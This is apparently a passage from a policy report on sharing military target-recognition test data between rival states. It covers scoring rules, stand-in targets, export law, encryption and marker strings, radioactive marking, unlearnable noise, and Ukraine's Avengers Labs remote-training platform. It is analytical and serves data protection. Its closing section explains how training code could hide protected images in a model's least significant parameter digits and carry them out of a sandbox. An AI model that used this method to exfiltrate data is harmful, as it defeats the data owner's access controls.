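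Without A's threat models, B could still train its agents to fight. Self-play would give them opponents that manoeuvre well, as it did in AlphaDogfight, but those opponents would fly B's aircraft and fire B's missiles. B couldn't learn from self-play how far A's missiles reach or how tightly they turn.

The stripped simulator would still be useful for testing whether B's interceptors stay clear of an airliner, obey an order to turn back and keep to their side of the border. King reports that the Air Force ran similar tests in July 2023, flying the XQ-58A agents on ordinary flying and navigation tasks and checking their safety guardrails before they met any simulated enemies. The skills B would be testing also make an interceptor more useful in a war, but B could practise them in free software, so A's simulator would add little.

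But this test can't show how the interceptors behave when they seem to be under attack, which may be when they are most likely to shoot at an airliner by mistake. To test that, A would have to add a missile to the simulator. If A used an accurate model of its own missile, B's agents could practise evading it. If A used an invented one, the agents might pass the test and still react differently to the real missile.

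## Protocols, metrics, test software and stand-in targets

A could keep its data and simulator and send B only the test's rules, scoring formulas and software. It could also build a test around something harmless, such as a civilian truck, instead of its launchers. These look like the safest artifacts to share.

### How a scoring rule can guide improvement

One argument is that no protocol, metric, test software or stand-in target is safe, because any rule that ranks systems by quality, even a one-line formula, is a capability input. A developer can use it to improve systems by trial and error, building several versions, scoring them, keeping the best and starting again.

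Suppose B tries two versions of its recognition software on a scan of 10 launchers and 10,000 buses. The first finds 9 launchers and wrongly flags 100 buses. The second finds 8 and flags 10. B can't say which is better until it decides how many wrongly flagged buses are as bad as one missed launcher. If that number is c, a simple score is

penalty = c × (launchers missed) + (buses flagged)

The first version scores c + 100 and the second 2c + 10, so the second is better whenever c is below 90. If A sends B this formula with c set at 20, B can use it to choose the second version and to choose among any versions it builds later.

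The history of machine learning partly supports the argument. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA turned AI researchers towards concrete, measurable learning problems in the late 1980s, which prepared the way for modern benchmarks. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI, cites Hardt's argument that shared metrics and fixed splits between training and test data have driven much of the field's progress since. But those benchmarks came with data, so their success doesn't show what a formula can do without data.

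A metric is also a poor guide once developers care only about the score. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) warns of this in models that simulate atoms, although it says benchmarks have helped that field overall.

### What the recipient still has to supply

To score anything with A's formula, B also needs pictures of launchers and buses, correct labels, computers to train and test each version, and engineers who know what to change. A labelled dataset provides the pictures and labels, which are the hardest to get when the equipment belongs to a rival.

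B could probably have written the formula on its own, since precision and recall are in textbooks and public documents discuss military measures too. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the Pentagon measure correct identification in satellite images, loss of performance under stress, resistance to manipulation and speed in urgent decisions. It also proposes a central store of metrics, lessons learned and performance data. The lessons and data would help a rival much more than the metrics, because they would show where American systems fail.

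A standard metric therefore adds almost no training value for a competent recipient. The number 20 in A's formula mainly affects what B aims for. B could already build either version, and A's formula favours the one that misses one more launcher but spares 90 buses.

Some metrics contain secrets, however. In the interceptor test, coming within 100 metres of the intruder counted as success. If A had chosen that distance because its aircraft can't survive a closer explosion, B could learn from the scoring sheet how near its missiles have to get. A could avoid this by using a distance unrelated to its aircraft.

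### Procedures and test software

A procedure can be more useful than a formula because it can reveal a fault that B's engineers didn't know to look for. Shaya recommends training and testing radar recognition software once with the vehicle hidden and once with the background hidden. This takes two extra training runs and no new pictures, and Shaya used it to show how much networks rely on the background in ATRNet-STAR. Shaya's advice is public, so A would add nothing by repeating it, but a method that A's testers had developed in secret could be more useful.

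Other procedures make a system safer by having it decide less often. Shaya also suggests comparing the angle of each new picture with the angles in the reference library, and passing the picture to a human analyst if the gap is large. The software then makes fewer confident mistakes, although it becomes no better at recognising launchers. A could share such a rule at little risk.

General test software contains no pictures of launchers, and B could write its own. Some test tools are more useful to a developer because their methods also work for training. A tool that checks whether software copes with noise has to make noisy pictures, and a tool that checks whether an enemy could fool it has to calculate misleading changes. Developers train with both techniques, as Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux did with simulated radar images. But both techniques are public, so A's tools would mainly save B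 some programming.

### Bucknall and Siddiqui's assessment

Bucknall and colleagues considered which kinds of AI safety research geopolitical rivals could work on together. They identified four risks:

- The work could make the most advanced AI systems more capable, including in harmful ways.
- It could improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other important technology.
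- It could give a partner opportunities to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these risks to four areas of cooperation.

| Area | Example | Reasons for less concern | Reasons for more concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used to train a model | It can be limited to facts that both sides already know | Inspectors may see other secrets |
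| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | They write down shared knowledge | States may shape standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | Much of it already exists | It has many uses, some of them harmful |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | They measure systems and don't directly improve them | They may reveal how to get more out of a system |

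Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research and protocol writing less challenging than work on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the last two. They expect protocols to be easier to agree on if the text specifies outcomes rather than actions. B would learn what to achieve from a requirement to flag fewer than one bus in 10,000, but it would also learn how to achieve it from an instruction to collect pictures of snow-covered buses in low sun.

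They make finer distinctions within the two harder areas. They think general evaluation software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Safety Institute, is unlikely to expose sensitive information, and they expect cooperation on it to avoid the main risks of sharing the evaluation methods themselves.

Methods for eliciting a system's best performance are riskier because developers can use them directly. Testers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

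Radar recognition offers a rough parallel. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested SARATR-X, a network that the Chinese group behind ATRNet-STAR had pre-trained on a large general collection of data. Inkawhich used five methods to adapt it to military vehicles. The network recognised 48 percent of the vehicles with the simplest method and 89 percent when Inkawhich retrained the whole network. A test procedure that specified the best method could therefore help a developer who didn't know it, though most would know this one, since retraining a whole network is common practice.

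Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a quantitative test of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to develop it. This is the scoring-rule argument again, and it is strongest for capabilities that are hard to measure. It seems weaker for target recognition, because any army can count hits and misses.

Their assessment is about AI safety research in general, and only part of it applies to weapons. The low risk they see in protocols depends on both sides already knowing what the protocol will contain, but one army may know much more than the other about where its systems fail. Verification is also harder, because an inspector may have to see a weapon to check a claim about it. The risk of helping a rival catch up matters more, since B could use the improved system against A. Their points about general evaluation software apply best, as long as A sends the software without military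 data or settings.

### Replacing the sensitive target

A stand-in target is a civilian, obsolete or invented object that testers use in place of a sensitive military one. It allows A to share pictures without showing its current weapons.

#### Civilian vehicles

If the concern is that B will fire on a bus, pictures of buses show the actual object at risk. Ten thousand bus pictures, with no launchers among them, can measure how often B's software wrongly flags buses. They can't measure whether the software still finds launchers, so a program that never raised an alarm would pass. B has good reason to test launcher detection with its own pictures.

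Trucks that resemble A's launchers are stand-ins in the stricter sense. If B's software can tell twenty similar trucks apart, it is probably good at fine distinctions, but it could still fail on the launcher.

#### Obsolete equipment

Equipment may not be safe to show even after its owner has retired it, because other armies may still use it and newer equipment may look similar. Camus and colleagues' networks often misclassified the T-72 as the older T-62. That similarity would make the T-62 a fairly realistic stand-in for the T-72, but it also suggests that software trained on the T-62 would already have learned much of what it needs to recognise a T-72.

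#### Invented objects

Invented objects can reveal the least, because they need not resemble anything in service. The geometric reference objects at the MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR sites are simple examples. A and B could agree on an object more like a vehicle, build it, and check whether B's engineers can train software to recognise it and test that software properly. A good result would increase A's confidence in B's methods, but A would learn little about how the software treats real buses and launchers.

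#### Protected objects

The laws of war protect medical vehicles and hospitals, so A and B have both already accepted that they should not attack them. Pictures of these vehicles and buildings could also save B some missiles, as the bus pictures would, and A would presumably accept B's saving.

A list of coordinates may be enough for hospitals. B can find the sites in its own satellite images and check that its software does not target them. B could also train the software on those images, but it would mainly learn to recognise hospitals.

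Ambulances are more difficult because radar does not record colour, so it cannot pick out a red cross that is visible in a photograph. If A builds its ambulances on the same chassis as its missile trucks, the two may look alike on radar, and B would also learn about the missile trucks from pictures of the ambulances. B, in turn, might worry that A would paint red crosses on its launchers once A knew that B's software spared anything with that mark.

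### What civilian vehicles teach software about military ones

ATRNet-STAR's forty civilian vehicle types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles, including tractors. Two sets of experiments have tested whether pictures of these vehicles also help software recognise other targets.

Liu and colleagues trained several networks on ATRNet-STAR, then adapted them to three other radar collections using only five labelled pictures of each target type. These networks did much better than ones first trained on ordinary photographs at recognising vehicles and aircraft, but there was no obvious difference for ships at sea. The benefit apparently depends on how much the new targets and their surroundings resemble those in ATRNet-STAR.

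Inkawhich measured the effect on military vehicles more directly. Inkawhich took DINOv2, a public network trained on photographs, and trained it further on radar images without labels. In this training, the program crops, rotates and blurs each image, and the network learns to recognise what the altered versions have in common. Inkawhich trained one network on about 110,000 radar images and another on the same images plus about 68,000 from ATRNet-STAR, then adapted both to military vehicles, again in five ways. The simplest matches each new image with the most similar labelled one.

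| Test on military vehicles | Simplest method, without civilian data | Simplest method, with civilian data | Best of five methods, without | Best of five methods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, radar angle changed by 2° | 96.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| MSTAR, radar angle changed by 13° | 86.4% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| SAMPLE, adapted on simulated images and tested on real ones | 59.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 79.3% |

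The last two columns are closer to marginal training value, which depends on the best system the recipient can build. On MSTAR, where the developer had real, labelled pictures of the military vehicles, the civilian data added at most 1.6 points. Inkawhich does not draw strong conclusions from a change of that size elsewhere in the results, because this kind of training varies from run to run. On SAMPLE, where the developer had only simulated pictures, the gain was 6.9 points. B would be in the same position as the SAMPLE developer if it had a 3D model of A's launcher but no radar pictures of it.

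The gain might be smaller for a developer with better methods, since researchers had already scored much higher on SAMPLE in 2021.

Some of the improvement on MSTAR may also come from the ground around the vehicles. When Shaya removed the vehicles from MSTAR's pictures, SARATR-X scored about six percentage points higher than a network pre-trained on photographs, although the two did equally well on whole pictures. Pre-training on radar images may therefore make a network more sensitive to the background. That sensitivity explains the SAMPLE result less well, because the ground in the simulated pictures differs from the real ground in the test.

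Removing the labels from stand-in pictures would do little to protect A, since Inkawhich's pre-training used no labels. The study's main conclusion is that "Data is gold, even if it's unlabeled", and Inkawhich recommends larger and more varied collections as the fastest way to improve such networks. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) place less weight on collection size and argue that the main limit is what a network has to predict during pre-training. If they are right, B might gain more from a better training method than from A's stand-in pictures.

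In all these tests, the developer still needed real or simulated images of the military vehicles. The network learned about radar images, and perhaps vehicles, in general from the civilian images, but not what a T-72 looks like.

### The trade-off between realism and secrecy

The more closely a stand-in resembles the real target, the better the test, because results on the stand-in are more likely to hold for the target. Training on the stand-in is also more likely to carry over to the target. An exact copy of A's launcher would give the best test of whether B recognises the launcher, and pictures of the copy would be as useful for training as pictures of the launcher itself.

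As a stand-in becomes less realistic, it may lose its value to A faster than its value to B. *Position* describes research that rebuilt the test sets of two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models kept their ranking on the new sets, but their accuracy scores changed. If stand-ins work similarly, B could learn from pictures of trucks which version of its software is better, but not how often that version will mistake a bus for a launcher. B's engineers need the ranking to improve the software, while A needs the error rate to know whether its buses are safe. However, a rebuilt photo collection is much closer to the original than a truck is to a launcher, so even the ranking might not hold.

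B also has reason to be careful with stand-ins because of the problem Shaya found with incomplete collections. If B's only pictures from some angle are of A's trucks, its software may label A's launchers as trucks. A might welcome that mistake, and B might suspect A of planning it.

The trade-off is weakest when the picture shows the object A wants to protect. A bus picture is completely realistic for testing whether B flags buses, and it reveals nothing about a launcher's shape. The picture is less useful if B confuses buses with launchers because B has never had good pictures of launchers.

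### How the artifacts compare

The ranking below runs from lowest to highest marginal training value. It is a judgement based on the assumption that B has competent engineers, plenty of ordinary pictures and few good pictures of A's equipment.

| Artifact | Marginal training value | Usefulness for assurance | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard metrics | Almost none | Low alone | B can write them, but both states need the same ones to compare results |
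| General test software | Very low | Medium | B can replace it, and it makes tests repeatable |
| Protocols that specify outcomes | Very low | Medium to high | They set a standard without explaining how to reach it |
| Coordinates of hospitals | Very low | High for those sites | B can check its software on its own images of them |
| Invented objects | Low | Low to medium | They test B's methods but not its performance on real targets |
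| Procedures for finding faults or eliciting peak performance | Low if public, possibly high if secret | High | They can show B how to improve its software as well as how to test it |
| Civilian vehicles, including buses | Low to medium | High for wrongly flagged civilians, low for missed launchers | They show the objects at risk, but also teach general features of radar images |
| Ambulances on a military chassis | Medium to high | High | They need protection, but may look like military trucks to radar |
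| Obsolete equipment | Medium, or high if it resembles equipment in service | Medium to high | The resemblance improves both the test and the training |

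## Licences, export controls and markings against training use

If a useful test needs real pictures of launchers, A could send them on condition that B uses them only for testing. A government can set that condition through export law, and the owner of the data can set it through a licence. A could also alter the pictures so that training on them leaves a trace or fails.

### American arms export rules

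The US State Department controls arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Exporting a listed weapon, or technical data about one, normally requires the department's approval. According to eCFR's *Technical data*, the term covers information, including photographs, required to design, develop, produce, operate, test or modify a weapon, as well as classified information about weapons.

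The definition doesn't mention datasets or machine learning, so it is arguable whether it covers A's labelled pictures. The list of controlled weapons, also on eCFR, includes imaging systems that combine several bands of light and identify military targets automatically. If B is building something similar, A's pictures look like information required to develop or test it. But B could develop the software with other pictures, and a photograph of a launcher's exterior isn't enough to build one. The definition doesn't specify how necessary the information has to be. If A's pictures are secret, there is much less doubt that the rules cover them.

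The regulations also cover advice. In the copy on the website CustomsMobile, a "defense service" includes helping foreigners to develop, test or modify a weapon, even a foreign-made one. An American engineer who warned B that its targeting software confuses buses with launchers might therefore need a licence, even without sending any data. The regulations set a policy of refusing licences for China, so they mostly prevent sharing with China.

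Information in the public domain is exempt. It can enter the public domain through libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, university research that is ordinarily published, or a release approved by the responsible government department. MSTAR presumably entered through an approved release, and the regulations place no condition on how people use it now.

CustomsMobile's copy of the ITAR definition of public domain lists ways to make information public, starting with newsstands and bookstores, but the list does not include websites. The University of Washington nevertheless tells researchers in *Public Domain (ITAR)* that a website open to everyone counts. The difference matters to a laboratory that wants to post radar images without asking the government first. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of technical data and public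 domain, but the department later left the definitions it had not settled to separate rules.

One provision comes close to banning training. Under the regulations, a recipient that changes the end use of a controlled item within its own country is making a retransfer, which normally needs new approval. If the exporting government had approved the images only for testing, training on them would arguably be such a change. Enforcement would depend on detecting it, which is harder with data than with weapons. American officials can visit a foreign depot and count the missiles they sold, but a recipient can copy a file and still show inspectors the original.

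### The Wassenaar munitions list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and technology to control. Each member applies the lists through its own laws. Its members include Russia but not China.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has two entries that cover simulators. The first covers equipment that trains soldiers or simulates military scenarios, including systems that generate images and interactive environments. The second covers software designed for military use that models, simulates or evaluates weapons, or that models military operations. A's interceptor simulator would probably fall under the second entry. It makes no difference whether the recipient wants the simulator for testing or training.

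The list has a separate entry for signature libraries. It defines a "library" as a collection of technical information "reference to which may enhance the performance of relevant systems", and it covers libraries designed for military use with listed equipment. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has the same definition, which is very close to the idea of a capability input.

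A labelled dataset might count as a library too, since software can perform better after training on it. But "reference" suggests something a system looks up while it works, as a radar receiver looks up a pulse in a table, whereas a trained network no longer needs its training pictures. The list defines software as programs, so a dataset isn't software.

That leaves "technology", which means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The list controls only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. Two thousand launcher pictures might meet that standard if B had no others, though it would be hard to argue that any single picture does.

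Technology in the public domain is exempt, as in the American rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines this as technology that people can pass on without restriction, and copyright restrictions do not take technology out of the public domain. Pictures that A publishes under a copyright licence forbidding training may therefore be free of export controls.

Richardson explains in *The Real Export Compliance Challenges of Simulation* that American controls on a simulator can depend on its performance, the technical data in it and the equipment it imitates. In July 2014 the US government moved controlled military training equipment from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. A help page from the software company Deltek quotes a version of the State Department's list that includes databases for simulating "test scenarios/models". This is the closest any of these texts comes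 to naming test data, but the list's wording may have changed since.

The table gives one interpretation of how the rules would apply to A's options if A were the United States. No published ruling appears to settle the uncertain cases.

| What A sends | Wassenaar munitions list | US arms export regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Combat simulator | Covered if designed for military use | Covered by these or by the Commerce Department's rules, depending on its contents |
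| Signature library for a weapon | Covered by name | Covered if classified, otherwise probable |
| Labelled pictures of launchers | Unclear | Covered if classified, otherwise unclear |
| Labelled pictures of buses | Probably exempt | Pictures probably exempt, but helping B use them may be a service |
| A warning that B's software misreads buses | Unclear | Possibly a service |

### The 2020 rule on training software

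In January 2020 the US government briefly regulated training software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain programs to any country except Canada. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls goods with both civil and military uses. A program needed a licence if it was designed to train image-recognition networks on geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and 3D measurements of the ground, and did all of the following:

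- It let a user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and save examples of what was and was not the target.
- It adjusted the examples of the target to a standard size, colour and orientation.
- It trained a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition network, on the examples.
- It used the trained network to find the object in other imagery by matching patterns of rotation.

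The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that a program lacking even one of these four features probably needed no licence. It also warned that separate programs might need one if they had all four when working together.

The rule covered the tool for making a labelled dataset but didn't mention the dataset itself. Controlling the tool was an odd choice if the aim was to slow a rival's target recognition, because free training programs were already common, unlike pictures of secret equipment.

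The control was temporary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended it for the second time in January 2022. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that the bureau's under secretary would have to find that any further extension served national security or foreign policy. The government planned to ask the Wassenaar members to adopt the control. If they didn't, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) expected the software to fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the Commerce Department's rules but not on its control list. Exporters can send such items to most customers without a licence.

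The Bureau of Industry and Security's table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, gives 6 January 2023 as the date for that change. CustomsMobile's copy, checked in June 2026, still gives the same date and shows no amendment after January 2022. The special licence requirement therefore seems to have lapsed in 2023, although the software is still in the table.

### Licences and access terms

A licence can forbid a specific use, such as training, without forbidding the transfer. The Pentagon already attaches conditions to its simulators. DSIAC's *Software User and Membership Agreement for the BRAWLER Software* (2025) requires people who want this air-combat simulator to accept that it may contain secret information closed to foreigners. They may not make it available to a foreign government without written American approval. American courts can punish signatories who break these terms.

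No court could order B's army to open its training records. Even between companies, a no-training clause is hard to enforce across that border. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier blocked accounts they suspected of it. A could not cut off B's access in the same way, because B would already have the files.

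If B's software fails for lack of good launcher pictures, a no-training clause may also forbid the fix that A wants. The clause makes sense only when B can use A's pictures to find the fault and its own to fix it. If A's pictures show only buses, A has little reason to want the clause.

A licence could still be useful if A and B expected to exchange data for years. B might keep its promise to receive the next set, provided it thought A had some chance of catching it breaking that promise.

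### Encrypted files and marker strings

Developers of language models often train on test questions accidentally because they copy large parts of the internet automatically. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that owners encrypt test files before publishing them and add a licence that forbids distributing altered versions. The key can also be public, because a program that collects web pages will find only unreadable characters, while a person can open the file in seconds.

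They also point out that testing a model over the internet gives the questions to the company that runs it. They advise testers to refuse to run a test unless the company offers a way to keep the test questions out of training.

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the owner puts in every test file. Developers who want to keep tests out of their training data can search for the string and delete any file that contains it. An owner can also check whether a language model can complete the string. If the model can, it almost certainly trained on a page that contained the string.

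BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, has such a string. OpenAI (2023) nevertheless disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

Both methods work only if the developer wants to avoid training on the test data. B needs the key to run A's test, and once it has opened the file, it can train on the pictures. It can also easily delete a marker string. The string wouldn't help A catch B either, because a recognition network trains on the pixels and labels, not on text stored elsewhere in the file.

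### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to keep a public test out of training, even when developers have reason to try. The benchmark is a checked, 500-problem version of the SWE-bench coding test. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

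The benchmark's problems and their fixes come from public software projects, which developers collect because they are good material for learning to program. Developers can therefore pick up the answers without cheating or even downloading the benchmark.

The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that has seen the original fix may pass such a test when a better programmer fails it, so leaked answers can distort a comparison more than the number of leaked problems suggests.

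Publishing a test would be the worst way for A to share it. Developers working for A's allies might train on the pictures by accident, and B's developers might do so deliberately. A could then no longer trust anyone's score on the test.

### Radioactive data

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to mark pictures so that their owner can later test whether a model was trained on them. The method relies on features, the list of numbers into which a recognition network first turns a picture. A list of 512 features defines a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the network learns the direction of each category from the centre of that space.

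1. For each category, the owner picks a random direction u in the feature space of a network it already has, and keeps u secret.
2. The owner changes the pixels of each picture very slightly, so that its features move in the direction u. A person can't see the difference.
3. A developer trains a model on the marked pictures. The model learns a direction w for the category, and the marks pull w towards u.
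4. The owner obtains the model and measures how closely the two directions agree.

The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

If the developer never used the marked pictures, the direction of u is random relative to w, and the cosine between them will be close to zero. With 512 features, its typical size is 1/√512, or about 0.044. If A measures 0.2 for the category "launcher", it has strong evidence that B trained on A's pictures, because chance would produce a value that high only about three times in a million.

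B's network would have different features from A's, so A would first have to work out how the two sets correspond. A could do this by running the same ordinary pictures through both networks.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet with three network designs. They could detect the marks with a p-value below 0.0001 even when they had marked only 1 percent of the training pictures. A model that had never trained on marked pictures would give such a strong result less than once in 10,000 times. The p-value does not measure how often the method catches models that did train on them.

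One percent of ImageNet is almost 13,000 pictures, and the researchers combined evidence from a thousand categories. A has 2,000 pictures in two categories, so its evidence could be much weaker. But if B added them to only 1,000 pictures of its own, two thirds of its training set would carry the mark. The researchers used ordinary photographs, so A would need to repeat the experiment with radar images before relying on the method.

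The greater obstacle is access to B's model, because A has to look inside it to measure w. Sablayrolles and colleagues also describe a version that compares the model's errors on marked and unmarked pictures, but A would still have to run pictures through B's targeting software. B would be unlikely to allow either, because A could use the same access to look for ways to fool the software. A might gain this access by capturing a drone, but probably too late to prevent anything.

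The marks would also not reveal some uses of the data. If B used A's pictures only to correct a 3D model of the launcher, then trained on images rendered from that model, it would still benefit a good deal, but its network would probably show no trace of the marks.

### Unlearnable examples

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to make training fail by adding noise to each picture. The noise makes the network's error almost disappear, so the network has little left to correct and learns almost nothing about the object.

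To find the noise, they solved

min over θ, min over δ, of L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the noise, f the network, θ the network's adjustable numbers and L its error. Ordinary training changes only θ. Huang and colleagues changed θ and δ in turn, so that the noise became an easy clue to the label. They limited the noise to 8 of each pixel's 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see.

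A standard network trained on normal CIFAR-10 photographs recognised about 95 percent of new ones. When the researchers added noise to all the training photographs, the figure was about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The effect largely disappears if the developer also has enough clean pictures, because the network can learn from those. That is a serious weakness for somebody who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system, but it would suit A, because B's software would be about as good as B's own pictures could make it and A's pictures would add little.

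The protection has proved less reliable than the first results suggested. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) found that it weakens greatly against adversarial training, which makes networks less sensitive to small changes, and they proposed stronger noise. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can learn useful features from the protected pictures even when the networks' scores look poor. They concluded that the noise doesn't guarantee protection.

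B also benefits from being able to wait. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) make this argument about similar protection for photographs of faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The owner has to choose the noise before releasing a picture and can't change it afterwards, while a developer can keep the picture until better training methods are available. A's noise would have to keep working for as long as its launchers stayed in service.

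Noise could also spoil the test. Because it makes the label easier to learn, it might make a difficult bus look more like a bus to B's software and hide the mistake that A wanted to reveal. Radioactive marks could affect borderline pictures too. A could check this by scoring its own software on the original and altered versions, but the result might not hold for B's software.

B has its own reason to refuse pictures altered with noise that stops a network from learning from them. Such noise is a form of data poisoning, and B can't easily tell it from noise that would teach its software to ignore A's launchers. B would probably ask for the originals.

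## Keeping the data at home: remote training and withheld test sets

A and B would have less to argue about if the pictures never left A's computers. Both remote training and a withheld test set allow this. In remote training, B sends its training code to A's computers, the code trains a model on A's pictures, and B takes the model home. With a withheld test set, B sends a finished model, A runs it on the pictures, and B gets back only a score. Remote training still gives B much more information, because a trained model contains most of what can be learned from the pictures and a score contains very little.

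### Ukraine's training platforms

Ukraine runs two military platforms for remote training. One is the Brave1 Dataroom, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes as a secure environment that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Ukrainian developers have to pass a security check before they can use it. Its first datasets were camera and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses, because Ukraine wanted interceptors that could find and destroy such targets on their own. According to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the images cover different sensors, weather and times of day.

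The other platform, Avengers Labs, also covers ground targets. The Ukrainian government launched the project on 12 March 2026. The prime minister said arms makers would be able to train models without direct access to sensitive databases, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The defence minister announced the same day that allies could use the data too, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

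By August 2026 Avengers Labs held 5 million annotated frames, which are single images with the objects marked and named. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones among the targets. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle, and the ministry keeps adding more.

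Companies apply through a website. The ministry checks that an applicant has no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against it and no operations in occupied territory. Approved companies sign a licensing agreement. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, which retells a New York Times report, and UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describe what happens next:

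1. The developer picks a type of target from a menu, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. This selects thousands or tens of thousands of images.
2. The developer submits code for training a model and checking it.
3. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. The developer doesn't view the footage and can't copy it.
4. The developer learns how often the model raises false alarms and how often it misses targets.
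5. The developer installs the trained model on the computer of a drone, ground robot or uncrewed boat.

The developer therefore takes away a working model but none of the frames. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), citing the same New York Times article, reports that Ukraine charges nothing for access but requires companies to give its armed forces licences for the software they create.

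The ministry says that a detection system trained on the dataset finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 percent figure is the system's recall. Its precision is unknown because the ministry doesn't say how many false alarms it raises. One company claimed a false-alarm rate below 5 percent during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, but this could refer to the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged or the share of alarms that are false. In the earlier scan of 10 launchers and 10,000 buses, a 5 percent rate would mean 500 false alarms under the first definition and about one under the second.

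#### Access for allies

Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026, when it signed an AI agreement with Ukraine. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced pilot projects with three British companies, including one for a system that uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at military bases. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets.

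A month later the UK Ministry of Defence invited proposals from companies and offered access to up to twelve of them, in *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. The companies must first pass Ukrainian export-control checks, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The British release gives a figure of over 6 million detections, which is compatible with the figure of 5 million frames because one frame can show several objects.

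*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine also removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to the platform, so that it doesn't endanger soldiers who are still fighting. These steps reduce the harm if data leaks from the platform itself.

Other allies have followed. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions a similar partnership with Germany, announced in April. Denmark joined Avengers Labs on 18 November. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says Danish developers may train, fine-tune and evaluate their own models and use the results in defence products, again without direct access to the dataset.

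### Why the capability leaves with the model

The marginal training value of A's data depends on how much it improves B's software, and where B trains that software makes little difference. B could train a model at home on all its own data, send the model to A's platform for further training on A's launcher pictures, and take it back. The software would improve almost as much as if A had sent B the files.

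Without its own copy of the pictures, B's engineers couldn't examine them to find out why the model fails on some, spot wrong labels, or correct a 3D model of the launcher. They also couldn't return in five years with a better training method unless A let them. A could stop access at any time, but it couldn't take back a model that had left. B could use that model to label its own satellite pictures, then train other models on them.

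A dishonest developer might also smuggle out the pictures inside the trained model. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied the case where an outsider supplies the training code, never sees the data, and later receives the model. They wrote code that hid training data in the least significant digits of the model's parameters, with little effect on accuracy.

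A model can be large enough to hold a whole test set. Suppose A has 2,000 radar images of 128 by 128 pixels, at one byte per pixel, or about 33 million bytes in total. A network with 25 million adjustable numbers of four bytes each takes up 100 million bytes. If B's code overwrote the two least significant bytes of every number, it could store 50 million bytes, more than enough for all the images.

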